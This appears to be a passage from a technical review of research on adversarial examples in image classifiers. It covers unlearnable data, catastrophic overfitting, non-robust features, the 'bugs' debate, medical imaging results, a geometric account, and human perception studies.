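Poor test accuracy alone does not prove that a network uses the perturbation to predict labels, so Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested this directly in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*. They generated perturbations with a linear classifier in 41 seconds, and training on the perturbed images cut a ResNet-18's test accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%. They then added randomly chosen training perturbations to clean test images. The network predicted the perturbation's label in 96.36% of cases, regardless of what the image showed.

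Adversarial training with a large enough budget to cancel the signal should force the network to learn from the picture. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues got 79.25% accuracy on clean test pictures with adversarial training at 8/255, compared with 80.59% when the training pictures carried no signal. Cai and colleagues found that adversarial training restored accuracy to between 83% and 85% for three older methods, but only to 10.80% for their own. The attack during training must have left their signal readable, either because its budget was too small or because it did not find the perturbation that cancels the signal.

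The effect also depends on the network's earlier training and on how many pictures carry the signal. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of CLIP, which had already been trained on pictures and their captions, their perturbations lowered its accuracy only from 90.52% to 86.24%. Liu and colleagues found that a network trained on 40% of the clean CIFAR-10 pictures was 88.56% accurate, and that adding the other 60% with perturbations made almost no difference. The signal cannot help the network classify the clean pictures, so the network still has to learn to recognise objects.

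### Catastrophic overfitting on unmodified images

Researchers added the signals in these experiments, so the results show which cues training favours but not whether natural images contain such cues. Catastrophic overfitting is some indirect evidence that they do, since it also happens on unmodified images.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the finest detail from CIFAR-10 images and repeated single-step training at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% that multi-step training reached on the same filtered images. Something in the fine detail therefore contributes to the collapse in robust accuracy, but it cannot be the whole cause, because filtering did not help at 16/255.

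The attack itself may also supply a label signal, because it uses the correct label to compute each perturbation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, therefore describe the collapse as a weaker form of what happens with unlearnable data. In their single-step training at 16/255, the final network classified 76.62% of images correctly under the single-step attack and none under a ten-step attack. When they added a term that discourages each perturbation from resembling the average perturbation for its class, training no longer collapsed, and accuracy under the ten-step attack rose to 33.99%. This supports their explanation but does not establish it, because other ways of regularising training also prevent the collapse.

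*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a related change on ordinary images. After the collapse, the network almost completely stops using features that several classes share. This would happen if the network relied on a separate cue for each class.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* offers a different explanation. It saved a network's weights every 100 batches during single-step training, along with a running average of past weights. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving gradually from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by about 70% of its initial value. The collapsed network's training loss was no lower, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the network gains from a shortcut. This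 suggests that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the loss.

Resetting the weights to their average whenever robustness dropped prevented the collapse in a modified form of single-step training. This failed in plain single-step training, where the weights drift in a consistent direction and eventually pull the average with them. Random drift alone would not do that, so something in plain single-step training must push the weights toward the fragile solution.

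## Whether real images carry such signals

A planted label signal is easy to study because the experimenter knows where it is. Nobody knows in advance what a natural one would look like, so Ilyas and colleagues searched for one indirectly. They collected perturbations that fool one network and tested whether a second network trained on them could classify ordinary pictures.

### Learning from mislabelled pictures

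The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network on ordinary pictures in the usual way.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture and perturb the picture so that the network assigns it to that class. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 budget is 0.5.
3. Label the perturbed picture as the target class. A cat perturbed towards "deer" still looks like a cat, but its label is now "deer".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

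Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In one version, each picture gets a random target class. In the other, all pictures of a class get the same target, so every cat becomes a deer and every deer becomes a dog. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on a restricted version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, at a budget of 3.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
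|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original categories are breeds of dog, so always answering "dog" is right 58% of the time if all categories are equally common in the test set. This cannot explain the 64.4%, because the fixed-target training set gives dogs a different label.

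In the relabelled sets, the perturbations are the main link between a picture and its label. If they exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network would learn nothing from them about ordinary pictures. The second network's accuracy implies that ordinary pictures contain similar patterns, associated with the same classes. These patterns are fragile, since a change of length 0.5 is enough to replace one class's patterns with another's.

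The fixed-target version also shows which cue the second network relies on more. Both the visible object and the perturbation predict the training label, but they lead to different labels on ordinary test pictures. A network that had learned from visible objects would label a picture of a cat "deer", while one that had learned from perturbations would label it "cat". On CIFAR-10, the second network gave the label expected from learning the perturbations 43.7% of the time and the label expected from learning the objects 16.2% of the time.

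As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change under such small changes to the input. The second network's accuracy on ordinary pictures then fell to 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. With fixed targets, it gave the wrong label that training had paired with the visible object 65.5% of the time.

Such patterns would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

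### Removing the fragile features

If fragile features in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training set should make an ordinary network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tried this with a "robustified" version of CIFAR-10. For each training picture x, they changed another, randomly chosen picture until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both pictures in the same way. They gave the result x's label. Features that the robust network ignores should then be unrelated to the label, because they come from the random starting picture.

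| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ℓ2 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robustified pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures built from a non-robust network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Ordinary training produced a partly robust network when only the data was changed. The control in the third row rules out the procedure as the cause. But the second network is far less robust than the one used to make its data, and the gap is wider against stronger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Under attack, the adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate, while the one trained on robustified pictures was only 2.0% accurate.

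Crawford and colleagues found that the second network was using fragile features again. They explain this by noting that a data set does not determine how a network computes its features. In Nakkiran's first construction, for example, the fragile raw coordinates and the robust rounded ones agree on all clean data. The robustified set therefore shows that the data contribute to fragility, but not that they fully determine it.

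### Leakage and "bugs"

A possible flaw in the relabelling experiment is that the perturbations also shift robust features slightly towards the target class. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measures this effect. For example, a perturbation towards "aeroplane" might make a picture slightly bluer, and blue backgrounds are a robust cue for aeroplanes. When the targets are random, even a slight shift is informative. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the perturbation moves it by 0.1 towards the target class. Random labels are unrelated to the original feature, so the average product of feature and label is 0 before the perturbation and 0.1 after it. A network could learn this weak relation and then apply it to ordinary pictures, where the feature has its full strength.

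Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained a new linear classifier on them alone, using the relabelled pictures. The new classifier was 23.5% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures when the training labels were random targets, and 6.81% accurate when they were fixed targets. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, but that is the result for restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%, so the robust features account for about a quarter of the accuracy above chance. This is a lower bound, because more complex robust features could leak too.

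Goh found no leakage with fixed targets, since accuracy in his test was below chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed the fixed-target set to avoid leakage. A perturbation too small to reverse a robust feature leaves it pointing to the wrong class. The 43.7% accuracy with fixed targets is therefore better evidence for fragile features than the higher 63.3%.

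A different objection is that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed such examples using ten extra networks, trained on the same data as the attacked network but from different random starting weights. The attack searched for a perturbation that makes the attacked network predict the target class while the other ten still answer correctly.

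At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this attack fooled the first network on 98.6% of pictures, but the same perturbations produced the target class in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. An ordinary attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on the first network and 52.1% on the new one. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with the non-transferring perturbations. The resulting network was 2.5% accurate on ordinary pictures, compared with 23.7% for a network trained with the ordinary attack. Nakkiran's network had instead learned to match the visible objects to their shifted labels, which it gave 75.9% of the time.

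Nakkiran also described a task in which the data contain no fragile direction. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tell black from white under changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it had memorised 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

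Engstrom and colleagues accepted these examples. They had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing a network's quirks would therefore not be enough to make it robust. They added that their explanation of transfer is consistent with perturbations that neither transfer to other networks nor work as training data.

How common each kind is depends on the budget. Crawford and colleagues took four networks trained like the one under attack and compared their average output on the original and the perturbed picture. They divided the difference by the typical difference between clean pictures of the two classes. A score near 0 means the perturbation hardly affects the other networks, and Crawford and colleagues call such a perturbation an adversarial bug. A score near 1 means it affects them about as much as a real change of class. The table gives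 their results for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.

| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack on this network uses patterns that the other networks share. Bugs make up most of the successful attacks only at 1/255. On an adversarially trained network, 36.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 still scored below 0.1, and that figure fell to 3.5% only at 32/255.

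The score measures agreement between networks of the same design, which could also come from a shared quirk unrelated to the data. Crawford and colleagues therefore compared training on the two kinds of perturbation. With fixed targets, training on ordinary perturbations gave 33.4% accuracy on clean pictures, while training on perturbations made by Nakkiran's method gave 7.8%. Bugs are also easier to remove. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct label for 85.7% of the pictures with non-transferring perturbations, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

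### How useful the fragile features are

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether fragile features help in tasks other than predicting labels. They made versions of CIFAR-10 containing mainly robust or mainly fragile features, and trained networks on them without labels to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in missing patches, or remove noise. They then put a linear classifier on top of each network to measure how much the network had learned about the classes.

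The worst result across these methods and ordinary supervised training, relative to training on ordinary pictures, was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for fragile ones. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This limits what "useful" means, but it does not undermine the comparison with the constructions, because a label coordinate of size 0.01 among 900 coordinates of size 1 would also contribute almost nothing to restoring a damaged input, even though it determines the label completely.

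Fragile features help predict labels in medical images as well as in photographs of objects. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran the relabelling experiment on five medical collections, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Networks trained only on relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh measured, because the targets were random, but Mouton and colleagues attribute it to fragile features alone.

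They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which should rely mostly on robust features:

| Collection and training | Clean pictures | Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

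Fragile features seem to add 10 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures here and to reduce accuracy by far more when picture quality changes. The comparison assumes that adversarial training discards fragile features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, observed this in a toy network trained to reconstruct 100 features, 70 of them deliberately weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70, while ordinary training could keep all 100. In real networks, adversarial training may also reduce accuracy in other ways.

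Fragile features can apparently mislead a network even on clean pictures. In *Natural Jammers* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained (robust) one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. There were 5,002 pictures that only the ordinary network classified correctly, and 2,140 (4.28%) that only the robust one did. Across 17 robust models, the share that only the robust model classified correctly ranged from about 3% to 5%.

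Zhang and colleagues then removed the fine detail from the 2,140 pictures, and the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. They take this as evidence that fine detail had caused its earlier errors. The test is biased towards that result because the ordinary network had misclassified all these pictures, so any change to its answers could raise its accuracy but not lower it. Two ordinary networks would also disagree on some pictures. Cropping 2% off the edges moved 738 pictures out of the group and 873 new ones in, as one would expect if many of them were close calls.

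In another experiment, they combined the fine detail of a misclassified picture with the coarse structure of a correctly classified one. The network gave the combination the first picture's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. The class patterns that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues planted determined a network's answer in any picture, but this natural fine detail affects the answer only together with the rest of its own picture.

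In the hard-to-learn constructions, the label signal is a single cue that is never wrong on clean data. Natural fragile features therefore differ from this signal. They are more like the many weakly informative coordinates in Nakkiran's first construction, although those coordinates are independent of one another given the label.

### A geometric alternative

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain adversarial examples without reference to useful features. They consider the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. If this set extends in almost every direction of the input space, any picture is likely to be close to it, and a small change will move the picture inside.

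To measure the region, they started from random noise and changed it step by step until the network was confident of the class. From many such samples, they computed the variance λ along each principal direction and then the effective dimension

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

This measure is 1 if the samples vary along only one direction, and equals the number of directions if they vary equally along all of them. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, while for real pictures of one class it was about 10. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower values, but even the most robust had values of about 250.

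Fragility may partly explain the higher dimension, rather than the reverse. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so its effective dimension is close to 3,072. If a tiny change to the noise is enough to make a fragile network confident, the samples remain almost pure noise and keep that dimension. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave less of the noise and can therefore lower the dimension.

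The geometric account is also compatible with label signals. A linear classifier that uses only the added coordinate assigns half of the input space to class 1, so its class 1 region also extends in every direction. We therefore cannot tell from a region's high dimension whether a network relies on a useful fragile feature.

### The evidence from human vision

Nakkiran and Bubeck et al. assume that a robust image classifier exists, because people recognise slightly altered pictures. But the worst perturbation differs from one classifier to another, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system to find the worst one for that person. Researchers therefore test people on perturbations designed to fool networks.

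*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* tested people on a small scale, using CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled its best network at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It estimated human accuracy under attack at about 90%. The true figure could be lower, because perturbations designed for people might fool them more often. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples show how misleading such a test can be. Perturbations designed for one network almost never make a new network give the target class, yet the same method would fool the new network nearly every time if aimed at it directly.

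People still classify 90% of the perturbed images correctly, so most of these perturbations leave the object recognisable and do not remove all the information about its class. This also suggests that no classifier that agrees with people can do much better than 90% at this budget. Salvatore and colleagues write that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people, but the paper does not measure human accuracy, and the claim is too strong for small images at 8/255.

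The measurements would be more conclusive if natural images had a universal perturbation like the one in the constructions, because researchers could then apply it and compare people directly with networks. Without one, human vision makes it plausible that a highly robust classifier exists but does not prove it. The best networks provide separate evidence, since they already withstand attacks on about three quarters of CIFAR-10 pictures at the same budget.

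### The missing evidence of hardness

Besides useful fragile features, the constructions require a base task that is hard to learn or to compute, and none of these experiments on natural images provided evidence of one.

Several of them suggest the opposite. Under attack, Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained network did far better than chance on CIFAR-10, and Mouton and colleagues' adversarially trained networks scored between 57% and 74% on the five medical collections. Existing training methods can therefore learn much of the robust part of these tasks.

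The fixed-target experiment also shows that a network can depend on fragile features even when it could use robust ones. The training pictures contained robust features that predicted the labels, and the control with the adversarially trained network confirmed that networks can learn such features. The network in the fixed-target experiment still relied more on the fragile ones. Simplicity bias or some other bias in training could explain this even if the robust task were easy.

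Hardness could still take a weaker form, in which efficient learners can robustly classify 75% or 80% of CIFAR-10 pictures but not the 90% that people seem to manage. To support this, researchers would need a reason why the remaining pictures are intractable, such as a reduction from a problem believed to be hard. The failure of current methods is not enough, because better training, more data and larger networks have repeatedly raised the record. Degwekar and colleagues' cryptographic argument makes such hardness seem unlikely for natural tasks but does not rule it out.
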